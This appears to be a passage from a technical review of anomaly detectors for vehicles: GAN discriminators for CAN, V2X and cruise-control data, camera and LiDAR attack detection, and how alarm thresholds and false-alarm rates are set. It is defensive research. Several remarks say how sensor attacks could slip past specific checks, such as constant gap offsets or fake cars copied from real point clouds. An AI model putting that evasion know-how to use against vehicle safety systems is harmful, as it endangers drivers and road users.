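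The GAN learns from normal sequences of speed, gap and acceleration. To score a new sequence, the detector searches for the closest sequence the generator can produce, as AnoGAN does. The anomaly score combines the difference between the two sequences' values with the difference between the discriminator's internal activations for them. It does not use the discriminator's final output. The search takes many steps for each sequence, and Li and colleagues call it time-consuming, whereas a VehiGAN critic needs only one pass.

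They compared the new GAN with their 2022 version, which used a recurrent network, and with an autoencoder. The last column follows from the other figures, which imply that about half of the test sequences were attacks.

| Detector | Attack | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 GAN, 2-second sequences | All three | 86% | 78% | 100% | about 28% |
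| 2022 GAN | Control commands | 66% | 62% | 81% | about 50% |
| 2022 GAN | False measurements | 75% | 67% | 100% | about 50% |
| 2022 GAN | Delayed measurements | 66% | 62% | 80% | about 50% |
| Autoencoder | All three | 61% | 56% | 100% | about 78% |

The new GAN caught every attack, but it also flagged more than a quarter of normal sequences. At that rate, a car scoring consecutive two-second sequences would raise about eight false alarms a minute. The best sequence length, six seconds, still gave a false positive rate of about 18%.

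The autoencoder's 61% is weak evidence against autoencoders. With a threshold that flags 78% of normal driving, almost any detector would look bad. Li and colleagues didn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the problem was the autoencoder's anomaly score or only its threshold.

The attacks were also less subtle than the name suggests. In the example simulations, ξ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and, assuming the usual notation, a variance of 5, so a typical disturbance is about 2.2 m/s². The simulated cruise control never accelerates at more than 0.6 m/s². Stern, Li and colleagues (2023) use similar random attacks in *Assessing the energy impacts of cyberattacks on low-level automated vehicles* and acknowledge that these may not be based on real ones. Wang, who worked on both GAN studies, argues in *An Analytical Framework for Modeling and Synthesizing Malicious Attacks on ACC Vehicles*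 (2024) that constant or random signals ignore the attacker's intentions and may benefit the compromised car.

The simulation also makes detection easier because every simulated car follows one formula, with one set of parameters for human drivers and another for cruise control. A program that recalculated the acceleration from the true speed and gap would detect tampering with the commands almost immediately. Real drivers and cruise controls don't follow a published formula so exactly, so the 2022 test on real recordings was more realistic in this respect.

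### Checking physical limits directly

The journal version of the follow-up, *Detecting subtle cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, still uses the GAN. More recent work on motion data often uses other methods. In *Robust detection framework for adversarial threats in Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Ness (2025) trained ordinary classifiers on labelled attacks against convoys of self-driving vehicles, and the best one reached 83.91% accuracy.

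In *TRACER*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to cruise control with an alarm based on physical limits. The team includes Tianyi Li, the first author of both GAN studies. They argue that a small error in reconstructing or predicting speed does not guarantee safety, because the car may still be unreasonably close to the one ahead.

TRACER uses a standard formula for how a driver follows another car, with parameters fitted to cruise control data. From the reported gap, speed and relative speed, it calculates how strongly the acceleration should respond to a small change in each of the three. For the gap, the sensitivity is

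$$\beta_1 = \frac{2\zeta\,(s^*)^2}{s^3}$$

where s is the reported gap, s* the desired gap at the current speed and ζ the maximum acceleration. The researchers record the lowest and highest value of each sensitivity in attack-free simulated driving. An alarm follows whenever any of the three leaves its range.

With the parameters from the 2023 GAN study, the desired gap is 50.3 metres when both cars travel at 20 m/s. If the true gap is also 50.3 metres, β₁ is 0.024. If an attacker reports 30 metres instead, β₁ rises to 0.112, nearly five times as high, and may leave the normal range. If the attacker reports 55 metres, β₁ falls only to 0.018, the value for a car that really is 55 metres behind at that speed. That would not trigger an alarm if normal driving includes such gaps, even though the false value makes the car move closer to the one ahead.

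TRACER's alarm examines one moment at a time. Comparing successive moments could catch some of what it misses, because the gap to the vehicle ahead must change at the rate given by the relative speed. This check fails if the attacker adds the same five metres to every gap, just as VehiGAN's comparison of a V2X sender's speed with its change of position fails on a constant position offset.

After an alarm, a neural network takes over and chooses the car's speed from a reconstruction of the true measurements. Yang, Liu and colleagues train this network with two discriminators, one on clean data and one on noisy data, so that its driving resembles attack-free driving. The discriminators have no part in raising the alarm. In six attack scenarios, the network restored normal driving more accurately than the alternatives they tested.

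## Building a detector for camera and LiDAR data

GIDS and VehiGAN score at most a few thousand values at a time. A Cityscapes image has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.3 million values. Training a GAN on images that large is difficult, so researchers shrink them or cut them into patches. Shrinking can erase a small defect, and cutting removes the scene around it.

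The variety of normal scenes is probably a bigger problem than the number of values in each input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, the same as a window in GIDS, yet an ordinary discriminator averaged an AUROC of only 0.647 on these photographs, while the one in GIDS reached at least 0.996 on CAN traffic. CAN traffic repeats many times a second, whereas two normal street images may have hardly any pixel values in common because the light, weather, buildings and road traffic differ.

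An adversarial perturbation may also barely change the image. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two driving programs in the CARLA simulator. One attack changed no colour value by more than 8, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It cut one program's driving score on a 1.1 km test route from 100 to 5. The score combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

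### Scoring a steering command against the image

Patel and colleagues avoided judging the whole image. Their discriminator judges only whether a steering command suits it. Its output is called the energy, which should be low for a suitable command and high for any other. If x is the camera image, u the driver's recorded command and G(z) a command from the generator, the two training losses are

$$L_D = D(u,x) + \max\big(0,\; m - D(G(z),x)\big) \qquad L_G = D(G(z),x)$$

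The margin m is a positive number, and a fake adds to the discriminator's loss only while its energy is below m. If m is 1, a recorded command with an energy of 0.1 and a fake with an energy of 0.3 give a loss of 0.1 + (1 − 0.3) = 0.8. Training the discriminator lowers this loss by reducing the recorded command's energy and raising the fake's. The generator is trained to produce commands with low energy, so the fakes become harder to reject.

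On the vehicle, the monitor compares the controller's command with the lowest-energy command. The energy is a squared error between a command and a prediction based on the image, so the monitor resembles a second steering network that checks the first. Patel and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary steering network, trained without a generator, would do as well.

Tests of the monitor used a small vehicle in a corridor and recordings of a car on public roads. To create anomalies, a human driver steered the small vehicle into a wall, once by turning right too late and once by turning left too early. The monitor received the human's commands as if the controller had issued them. In the plotted examples, the energy was lowest near the correct command for normal driving, and the crash commands lay far from the minimum. The evidence is a few such plots, with no detection or false positive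 rates.

All the camera images were also genuine. Patel and colleagues list sensor failures and attacks among the causes the monitor should catch, but mud on the lens would affect the input to both the controller and the discriminator, so the discriminator might accept the controller's wrong command. Their second monitor is more likely to detect problems outside the controller. It predicts the next image for each of 15 steering commands, finds the prediction most like the real image, and compares that prediction's command with the one the vehicle received. This could reveal a slippery road or a steering failure, but again the evidence is a few plots.

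### Scoring features instead of pixels

OpenGAN, the image detector by Kong and Ramanan, uses a perception network, which the vehicle may already have. This network turns pixels into features, which are numbers that describe the image's content, and uses them to recognise objects. OpenGAN takes the features from the layer just before the network's final scores. Its generator produces fake features, and its discriminator learns to distinguish them from the features of normal data.

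The full version also trains on real outliers. With weights λₒ for the outliers and λ_G for the fakes, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+\lambda_o\,p_{\text{out}}(x)+\lambda_G\,p_g(x)}$$

where x is now a set of features and p_out is the density of the outliers. This is the formula for Tian and colleagues' GAN with adjustable weights.

Kong and Ramanan first tested the version trained without outliers on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They treated 20 classes as normal and the other 180 as abnormal, and averaged the results over five random choices of classes. The AUROC was 0.795 with pixels and 0.907 with features. Both figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from validation images that were also used to help choose the checkpoint.

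The Cityscapes experiment is closer to driving. The perception network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or car. Kong and Ramanan treated everything outside those classes as abnormal, including strollers, wheelchairs and street stalls. The discriminator scored each pixel, and the scores form a map of where the unfamiliar objects are.

| Method | Outliers in training? | AUROC |
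|---|---|---|
| Discriminator on pixels | No | 0.549 |
| Discriminator on features | No | 0.709 |
| Perception network's own confidence | No | 0.721 |
| Perception network run repeatedly with random parts switched off | No | 0.767 |
| Ordinary classifier on features | Yes | 0.861 |
| Full OpenGAN on features | Yes | 0.885 |

Using features helped a great deal, but a discriminator trained only on normal data and fakes still did slightly worse than the confidence score the perception network already produces. Most of the later improvement came from real outliers. An ordinary classifier trained on them reached 0.861, and adding the generator raised this by only 0.024. The generator was more useful when outliers were scarce. The ordinary classifier did worse than the discriminator trained without any outliers when it had about ten outlier images to train on, but better when it had about 50.

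All the discriminators in the table also relied on real outliers for checkpoint selection. An engineer could do the same for a camera by photographing streets through a dirty lens, scoring those images and clean ones with every checkpoint, and keeping the checkpoint that best separates the two. Dirt would then not count as an unseen fault in the final test.

None of the outliers in these experiments was a fault or an attack. The results show that features help to find unfamiliar objects, but the same features may be poor at revealing a failing camera. A perception network learns to ignore blur and colour changes so that it can recognise a car in different conditions, and it may therefore discard the evidence of a fault.

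### A detector that fails on real streets

Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, tested whether a GAN detector that worked on handwritten digits would also work on street images. They chose GANomaly, in which the generator compresses an image to a short code, rebuilds the image, and compresses the rebuilt image to a second code. The anomaly score is the difference between the two codes. The discriminator helps in training but isn't used to calculate the score.

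After GANomaly roughly reproduced the published results on digits, it was trained on 6,239 images from Berkeley DeepDrive, a varied collection of road scenes. The test set had 902 normal images and 957 abnormal ones, which contained a rider, train, motorcycle or bicycle, objects absent from the training images. The original score flagged about half of the images in each group, no better than chance. A second version of the score, which used the same network to produce both codes, flagged 16 normal images and 3 abnormal ones.

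The generator was supposed to rebuild unfamiliar objects badly, but it rebuilt a motorcycle just as well as the rest of the street. Some labels also made the task unfair. One image labelled as containing a train had no visible train, and in another the train looked like a building. A bicycle may fill only a small part of the picture, so a score for the whole image can easily miss it.

The paper also reports an accuracy of 96.3%, but Habib and colleagues got this figure by rescaling the scores of normal and abnormal images separately, each group by its own highest and lowest score. That requires knowing which images are abnormal before the detector has judged them, so the figure does not show that the detector works. They concluded that GANomaly failed on driving scenes.

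### Detecting adversarial perturbations

An unfamiliar object changes many pixels, while a perturbation may change each pixel only slightly. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that ordinary GAN detectors therefore often miss perturbations. Their detector also uses the class that the attacked classifier predicted as evidence.

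Their discriminator has two outputs, like the one that Zhao and colleagues used for CAN messages. One is D(x), the probability that the image is real. The other is p_D(c|x), the probability that the image belongs to class c. If the attacked classifier chooses class ĉ, the discriminator's score is

$$S_d = \log D(x) + \log p_D(\hat{c}\mid x)$$

The detector flags inputs with low scores. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a 6 so that the classifier labels it a 7. The change is too small to affect D(x), which stays at 0.5, but the discriminator still identifies the picture as a 6 and gives the class "7" a probability of 0.01, so the score is about −5.3. A genuine 7 with the same D(x) and a class probability of 0.95 would score about −0.7. The discriminator acts largely as a second classifier, and disagreement between the two classifiers signals an attack.

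Wang, Miller and Kesidis measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 20%, so the maximum area is 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range. Random guessing would average 10%. The table shows the detector's average for an optimised attack, which searches step by step for a small perturbation, and a one-step attack, which makes a single, usually larger change.

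| Detector | CIFAR-10, optimised | CIFAR-10, one-step | TinyImageNet, optimised | TinyImageNet, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional discriminator | 94% | 91% | 77% | 75% |
| Mixture of bell curves fitted to the classifier's activations | 80% | 89% | 66% | 69% |
| f-AnoGAN, which ignores the class | 29% | 28% | 29% | 33% |

This is one of the clearest successes for a discriminator's own output. On CIFAR-10, a score based on how well the generator could rebuild the image averaged between 9% and 13%, about the same as guessing, because the generator rebuilt even clean photographs badly.

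The test images were no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and each showed one object. A traffic sign recogniser works on similar small crops, so it is the most natural place to try the method in a car. An object detector that finds many objects at once doesn't give a single class for the whole image, so an engineer would have to score each detected object separately. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the discriminator.

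Unlike OpenGAN, this discriminator worked best on pixels. It did slightly worse on features from the classifier's first layer, and features near the classifier's output were less useful still. At the last layer before the output, pictures of cats that an attacker had altered to pass as dogs lay close to genuine dogs, because the attack is designed to move them there. An engineer who wants to catch both unfamiliar objects, such as strollers, and adversarial perturbations may therefore need two discriminators, one near the end of the perception network and one near the pixels.

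### Attacks on the camera itself

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector for attacks on driving cameras, but without a GAN. They simulated three attacks: sound that disturbs the image stabiliser and blurs the picture, electromagnetic interference that produces coloured strips, and the small perturbation that adds ghost objects. Their network, AD², receives images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. One part of the network compares images across cameras and another compares them across time, since an attack may make them inconsistent.

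After training on 11,210 labelled examples, AD² correctly classified all 4,450 test examples from a different route, taking 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor. An older and much larger network classified 98.1% correctly. Two detectors based on kernel principal component analysis, which looks for images outside the pattern of normal data, classified about 40% correctly. They identified all the blurred images but labelled nearly everything else, including normal images, as the interference attack.

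The perfect score applies to a narrow task, because AD² had trained on examples of all three attacks from the same simulator. Kim, Im and colleagues, by contrast, withheld an attack from training in their work on CAN messages. A sticker on a traffic sign might also pass the consistency check, since it is a real object that looks the same to every camera and from one moment to the next. The 40% result is more relevant to a discriminator trained on normal data, because it shows that blur is easy to notice but interference and small perturbations are not. Nobody appears to have tested a GAN discriminator on these three attacks.

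### Dirt, glare and lost returns

Faults are easier to imitate than attacks, and an engineer can produce as many examples as needed by damaging clean recordings in software. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for eight camera faults and five LiDAR faults. Their program records which parts of each input it damaged and how badly. A network then learns to estimate how unreliable each part is, and the driving software gives less weight to the less reliable ones.

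The table shows how much several simulated faults raised the average estimate. The faults differ in severity, so the last column doesn't rank them by difficulty.

| Sensor | Simulated fault | Average severity | Unreliability compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Motion blur | 91% | 29.1 times |
| Camera | Glare | 70% | 22.8 times |
| Camera | Mud or debris on the lens | 59% | 11.8 times |
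| Camera | Low light | 60% | 7.1 times |
| Camera | Wrong colour balance | 11% | 1.1 times |
| LiDAR | Blocked wedge of the view | 64% | 37.7 times |
| LiDAR | Returns lost with distance | 52% | 6.2 times |
| LiDAR | False returns from dust | 18% | 3.2 times |

The reliability estimates improved driving in the simulator. When both sensors were faulty, the average driving score was 38.2, compared with 24.5 for a similar system without them. The test used the same kinds of fault as the training, though some were more severe. Tao and colleagues did not turn the estimates into an alarm, so they have no detection rate or false positive rate to compare with a discriminator's.

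The simulated faults could still improve a GAN detector. An engineer could use the damaged images to choose a training checkpoint, or add them to the fake examples that train the discriminator, as Murase and Fukumizu did with degraded pictures. Scoring several consecutive images together would also help, because mud on the camera stays in the same place in the picture while the street moves past.

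### The gap in the LiDAR evidence

No published study appears to have tested a GAN's discriminator on spoofed point clouds. Part of the reason may be that the points are unordered and their number changes from scan to scan, so an engineer must either convert each point cloud to a regular grid first or use a network designed for point lists.

The closest published work is *Quantifying point cloud realism through adversarially learned latent representations* (Triess, Peter and colleagues, 2021). They trained a network on real and synthetic point clouds to score how realistic each small region looks. An adversarial part of the training discourages the network from learning which dataset a cloud came from, so that the score depends less on the particular sensor and streets. They also used the score to find anomalies in point clouds.

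A follow-up on the same idea, *A Realism Metric for Generated LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022), distinguishes such a score from a GAN discriminator, which accepts only one data distribution as realistic. That could be a problem for a fleet with several LiDAR models, because a discriminator trained on recordings from one model might flag every scan from another.

Rain, fog and dust leave false points in the LiDAR point cloud. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) describes a quality score for these conditions and for failures inside the sensor. The score uses only the positions of the points and the strength of the returns, and it needs no training or labels. The researchers found it effective on public-road recordings from several types of LiDAR, so it is a sensible baseline for a discriminator meant to detect LiDAR faults. Weather may also affect the detection of attacks. Capraru,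 Lupu and colleagues, who study LiDAR spoofing in rain, write that earlier research on attacks and defences largely ignored weather.

### Unfamiliar objects in the point cloud

Methods that don't use a GAN have recently become much better at finding unfamiliar objects in LiDAR data. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network that assigns each point to a known class, such as road or building. Common classes have far more points than rare ones, which distorts the network's confidence. The method learns the usual pattern of the network's outputs for each class and adjusts the anomaly score accordingly.

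The training data also included artificial obstacles. A program picks a patch of road in a recorded scan and raises part of it into a smooth, irregular bump. These bumps serve the same purpose as a GAN's generated samples, but the engineer decides where to put them.

The test data came from the STU benchmark, which contains real obstacles on the road, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. The method reached an average precision of 61.3%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method. Average precision summarises precision over all detection rates and is a strict measure when anomalies are rare. The earlier method's AUROC of 0.867 would have looked respectable by itself. On the validation data, training with only the bumps as abnormal examples gave an average precision of 67.1%, while training with only the points that human labellers had left out of the known classes gave 2.1%. The choice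 of abnormal examples therefore had a large effect, as the theory of the discriminator would suggest.

A detector of unfamiliar objects is unlikely to flag a convincing fake car, because the car's points resemble a class that is well represented in the network's training data.

### Spoofed cars and hidden cars

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) measured how often LiDAR attacks fool nine current object detectors. They simulated attacks lasting 32 scans, or about three seconds, on real driving recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. They added a fake car by copying the points of a real one from another recording, and hid a car by removing most or all of the points in a sector of the view around it. They based the size and success rate of the simulated attacks on experiments with real lasers.

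The table gives results for three of the detectors. The middle column is for a fake parked car with 500 to 1,000 points, and the last is for hiding a car by attacking a 60° sector.

| Object detector | Average precision without an attack | Fake car accepted | Real car hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, one scan | 65.7% | 32% | 77% |
| MSF, eight scans | 74.4% | 54% | 54% |
| PTT, 32 scans | 74.9% | 50% | 50% |

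Detectors that performed better on normal data were harder to blind but easier to fool with a fake car. They may be easier to fool partly because engineers commonly paste recorded cars into other scans to provide more training examples, so a spoofed car looks like the training data. When the attack covered a narrower 20° sector and removed every point in it, all nine detectors missed at least 94% of the targeted cars.

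*ATLAS* tests object detectors and includes no spoofing detector, but its recordings alternate between normal and attacked stretches, so researchers could use them for the missing test of a discriminator. A discriminator that scores one object at a time would probably fail, because the fake car's points come from a real car. To detect the fake, a discriminator would have to examine the car's surroundings or earlier scans, because a car that suddenly appears is suspicious. Removal attacks, which hide real cars, pose a different difficulty because a blocked sensor also leaves an empty wedge in the scan.

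Physical checks already use some context, such as occlusion and earlier scans. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presents CARLO, which checks whether the points in and behind a detected car show that it blocks the laser, as a real car would. CARLO cut the average success rate of fake-car attacks to 5.5%. Attacks at that time used about 140 points, but newer equipment can inject thousands. *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems* (Cho et al.) presents ADoPT, which uses earlier scans to predict where groups of points should be and compares the prediction with the new scan. It detected more than 85% of added objects with a false positive rate below 10%.

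A discriminator might learn both kinds of regularity from normal scans. It would need to do at least as well as these checks to be worth the effort, and nobody has yet compared the two.

In a jamming attack, the attacker floods the LiDAR sensor with rapid laser pulses until the point cloud is almost random. A detector may well notice that something is wrong, but the point cloud may hold too little information to tell which points are false. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that the false points are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones in the cloud.

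One study used the full waveform, the record of returning light over time from which the sensor picks each point. A LiDAR fires several lasers at once, and the attacker's pulses reach all the lasers' receivers in the same pattern, while genuine reflections differ with the objects they hit. A network trained on simulated waveforms used such differences to recover 92% of the vehicles hidden by the attack in real tests with a stationary car, and 73% while driving. Most LiDARs discard the waveform after finding its peak, so a carmaker would need the sensor's manufacturer to provide access to it.

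## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

A discriminator produces a score, and engineers must choose the threshold at which that score triggers an alarm. GIDS and the semi-supervised CAN detector use fixed thresholds. VehiGAN sets its threshold at a high percentile of its scores on normal data. Other engineers test several thresholds on recorded attacks and keep the best one.

### A fixed value

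Some normal windows scored below the GIDS threshold of 0.1, and Seo and colleagues attributed this to sampling error. Kim, Im and colleagues used the same threshold, 0.5, for every withheld attack.

A fixed threshold gives a steady false alarm rate only if normal data keeps getting the same scores. In an ordinary GAN those scores can change, because D* depends on the generator as well as on the data. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.1 flags 0.008% of normal data if the generator's standard deviation is 1.2, and 0.55% if it is 2. An engineer who retrained the GAN on the same recordings and got the wider generator would have about seventy times as many false alarms.

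A threshold of 0.5 is easier to justify because labelled normal windows and attacks fix the ends of the scale at 0 and 1. It still doesn't correspond to any particular false positive rate, and a software update that changes the traffic could push normal windows past it.

### A percentile of scores on normal data

Shahriar and colleagues set each VehiGAN critic's threshold between the 99th and the 99.99th percentile of its anomaly scores on normal data. This lets the engineer choose a false positive rate between 1% and 0.01% in advance. The engineer recalculates the percentile after retraining, so a change in the scale of the scores doesn't affect that rate.

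The paper is inconsistent about which data to use for setting the threshold. Its overview mentions the validation set, but the detailed description uses the training windows. Normal data that the network has never seen is a better choice. Training raises the discriminator's output on the training windows in particular, so they tend to look more normal than new windows, and a threshold based on them is too strict.

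Suppose that the anomaly scores of training windows follow a bell curve, and that new normal windows score half a standard deviation higher. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores then flags 3.4% of new normal windows instead of 1%. At the 99.99th percentile it flags 0.064% instead of 0.01%, more than six times the intended rate.

Fresh data also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, split the normal data in two, train on one part and score the other, the calibration set. If s is the anomaly score and the calibration set has n windows, a new window x gets the p-value

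$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration windows scoring at least } s(x)}{n+1}$$

The detector raises an alarm when p is at or below the chosen rate, say 0.01%. A new normal window is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration windows, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.01%. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, this bound holds when the new window comes from the same distribution as the clean data. It doesn't depend on the quality of the discriminator, although a useless discriminator would miss the attacks.

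The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), so a false positive rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 calibration windows. That is only five and a half minutes of CAN traffic, but it isn't enough in practice. The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, and Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" set can give a much higher rate. With 9,999 independent windows, there is a 14% chance that the true rate is more than double the target. With 99,999, the chance falls to 0.5%. Consecutive windows from one trip are far from independent, so the calibration data should come from many trips.

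A percentile threshold gives the expected false positive rate only if the car keeps meeting the conditions in the calibration data. Shahriar and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to normal V2X data, with thresholds at the 99th percentile. Noise of 1% had no effect on the false positive rate, but 2% raised it from below 1% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the critic. A new satellite receiver with slightly noisier positions could have a similar effect.

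*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that hidden attacks in the calibration data usually lead to fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, because attack windows with high scores raise the threshold. Suppose that 20 of 99,999 calibration windows, less than a second of traffic, come from an unnoticed attack and score higher than all the others. For a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which comes from an attack window. The detector will then miss about half the windows in any later attack of the same kind.

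VehiGAN averages its critics' thresholds as well as their scores. The averaged scores vary less than a single critic's scores, so fewer normal windows reach the averaged threshold. If five critics have bell-curve scores with a correlation of 0.5, averaging their 99th percentiles gives a false positive rate of about 0.13%, not the intended 1%, and the ensemble misses more attacks. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the averaged scores avoids this.

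### Tuning on known attacks

In *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark*, Blevins, Moriano and colleagues (2021) tested four detectors that look for messages arriving too soon. For each detector, they tried 18 thresholds on ROAD's attack recordings and reported the one with the highest F1 score. They acknowledge that the best thresholds may not carry over to other vehicles and that they do not resolve how to set a threshold without attack data.

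Tuning assumes that future attacks will score like the recorded ones. The scores of an attack that is harder to detect may all fall on the normal side of the threshold. Tuning for F1 also assumes that attacks are as common on the road as in the recordings. The table gives F1 for the invented detector from the first section, at each of its three thresholds and for two shares of attack windows.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1, 1% attacks | F1, 50% attacks |
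|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.88 |

When attacks make up 1% of traffic, the high threshold is best. When they make up 50%, the low threshold scores slightly higher (0.884 against 0.879) but flags a fifth of normal traffic.

Known attacks are more useful for checking a threshold than for choosing it. An engineer can use fresh normal data to set the threshold for a chosen false positive rate, then measure how many known attacks the detector catches.

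### False alarms per hour

A false positive rate is easier to judge as a number of false alarms per hour. At 1,954 messages a second, the Sonata's CAN bus fills 30.5 GIDS windows a second, or about 110,000 an hour. A 1% false positive rate therefore produces about 1,100 false alarms an hour, and a 0.01% rate produces about 11.

Seo and colleagues write that any false positive can seriously affect the driver's safety, but they don't state the false positive rate of the GAN discriminator in GIDS. Their results for flood attacks allow an estimate, if the windows don't overlap:

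1. The flood recording has 3,665,771 messages, which make 57,278 windows.
2. Of these, 17,128 contain an attack, which leaves 40,150 normal windows.
3. The detection rate is 99.6%, so the detector correctly flagged about 17,060 windows.
4. Precision is 96.8%, so those 17,060 are 96.8% of all alarms, and the other 3.2%, about 564, are false.
5. The false positive rate is 564 out of 40,150, or 1.4%.

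The published accuracy implies a different false alarm rate. At 97.9% accuracy, the detector misclassified about 1,203 windows. About 69 of these were missed attacks, which leaves 1,134 false alarms, a rate of 2.8%. Rounding is too small to explain the difference. The 1.4% rate is perhaps more believable, because the precision figures imply it for all four attacks, while the accuracy figures imply rates between 2.8% and 4.0%.

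The assumption about overlap looks safe, because Kim, Im and colleagues count 587,521 injected messages in the same recording. If a new window started at every message, there would be at least that many attack windows, not 17,128.

At a false positive rate of 1.4%, GIDS would raise about 1,500 false alarms an hour, or one every two to three seconds. At 2.8%, it would raise about 3,100. The detector of Kim, Im and colleagues has an F1 score above 99%, but it would still raise 80 to 190 false alarms an hour. This estimate assumes that their test data had the same share of attack windows as the GIDS recordings, in which case their precision figures imply false positive rates of 0.08% to 0.17%.

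Detectors that judge every message have more chances to be wrong. The best one in the study by Blevins and colleagues had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 99.2%. They calculate that it would raise 1,821 false alerts a minute, but they took 1.4%, the share of alarms that were false, and multiplied it by the number of messages instead of the number of alarms. Based on their figures, the rate would be about 70 a minute.

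VehiGAN scores 1.8 million windows an hour when 500 V2X messages arrive each second from fifty nearby vehicles. A threshold at the 99th percentile would give 18,000 false alarms an hour, and one at the 99.99th would give 180. Each alarm triggers a report to an authority that can revoke the sender's credentials, so false alarms can harm innocent drivers.

### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed with Bayes' rule that the false positive rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful an alarm is. If a is the share of windows that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

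$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{a\,d}{a\,d + (1-a)\,f}$$

In an invented but plausible case, a car suffers one ten-second attack in every 1,000 hours of driving, which is probably far more often than a real car would. Those 1,000 hours contain about 110 million windows, and 305 of them belong to the attack, so a, the fraction of windows that belong to an attack, is about 0.0000028. Suppose the detector catches 99% of attack windows.

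| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 2.7% |
| 0.0001% | 0.11 | 73% |

A perfect detection rate would barely change the last column. Even 2.7% makes the detector look better than it is, because all the correct alarms come from one attack. The driver would get about 11,000 false alarms for one real attack. Sensor faults are presumably more common than attacks, so a larger share of alarms would be correct if the detector also caught faults.

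Axelsson considered an example of a small computer network with two intrusions and a million log records a day. He concluded that the false positive rate had to be around 1 in 100,000, and expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm. The problem persists, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated that wrongly flagging 0.37% of the packets on one large network would occupy about 37,000 analysts at a time. He also recommends studying false alarms as closely as detected attacks to find out what causes them and which ones a simple filter could remove.

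### Waiting for several flagged windows

A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after several flagged windows. Two of the detectors tested by Blevins and colleagues required three suspicious intervals in a row, and another required three of the last six. The reasoning is that an attacker has to keep injecting messages to have a physical effect, whereas a random error soon passes.

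A detector with a false positive rate of 1% that raises an alarm on every flagged window would produce 1,100 false alarms an hour. If errors were independent, requiring three flagged windows in a row would reduce this to one every nine hours, because the probability of three consecutive false positives would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Errors on normal data are rarely independent, because whatever made one window unusual, such as hard braking, is usually still there in the next. Suppose that after a wrongly flagged window, the next one is also flagged 60% of the time. The 1,100 flagged windows an hour then come in about 440 runs. About 36% of runs (0.6 × 0.6) reach three windows, which gives about 158 false alarms an hour, over a thousand times the figure for independent errors. Requiring 13 flagged windows in a row would reduce this to about one an hour.

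Waiting for several flagged windows delays the alarm. Three windows of CAN traffic last about 0.1 seconds and 13 last 0.43 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 13 metres in 0.43 seconds. A rule that needs three flagged windows also misses any burst of forged messages shorter than one window, because such a burst can touch at most two.

Requiring three flagged windows out of the last six, instead of three in a row, misses fewer attacks when the detector is unsure. If it independently flags each attack window half the time, the chance of an alarm within six windows is 66%, compared with 31% for three in a row. But if it independently flags 1% of normal windows, three of six are flagged about twenty times as often as a given three in a row.

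Overlapping windows make errors more correlated. A single jump in a reported position appears in ten consecutive VehiGAN windows, so requiring three alarms in a row would do little to suppress that error. Three windows that don't overlap would give more independent evidence, but they take three seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 90 metres.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses the size of each p-value instead of counting flags, after finding that alarms based on single inputs were too sensitive for driving. The detector multiplies together one factor per recent input. In a simple version, the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The total keeps growing only if small p-values keep coming. In a simulator, with rain disturbing an emergency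 braking system, the full method gave very few false alarms and a detection delay below one second. The theory assumes independent p-values, but those from consecutive camera images are not independent.

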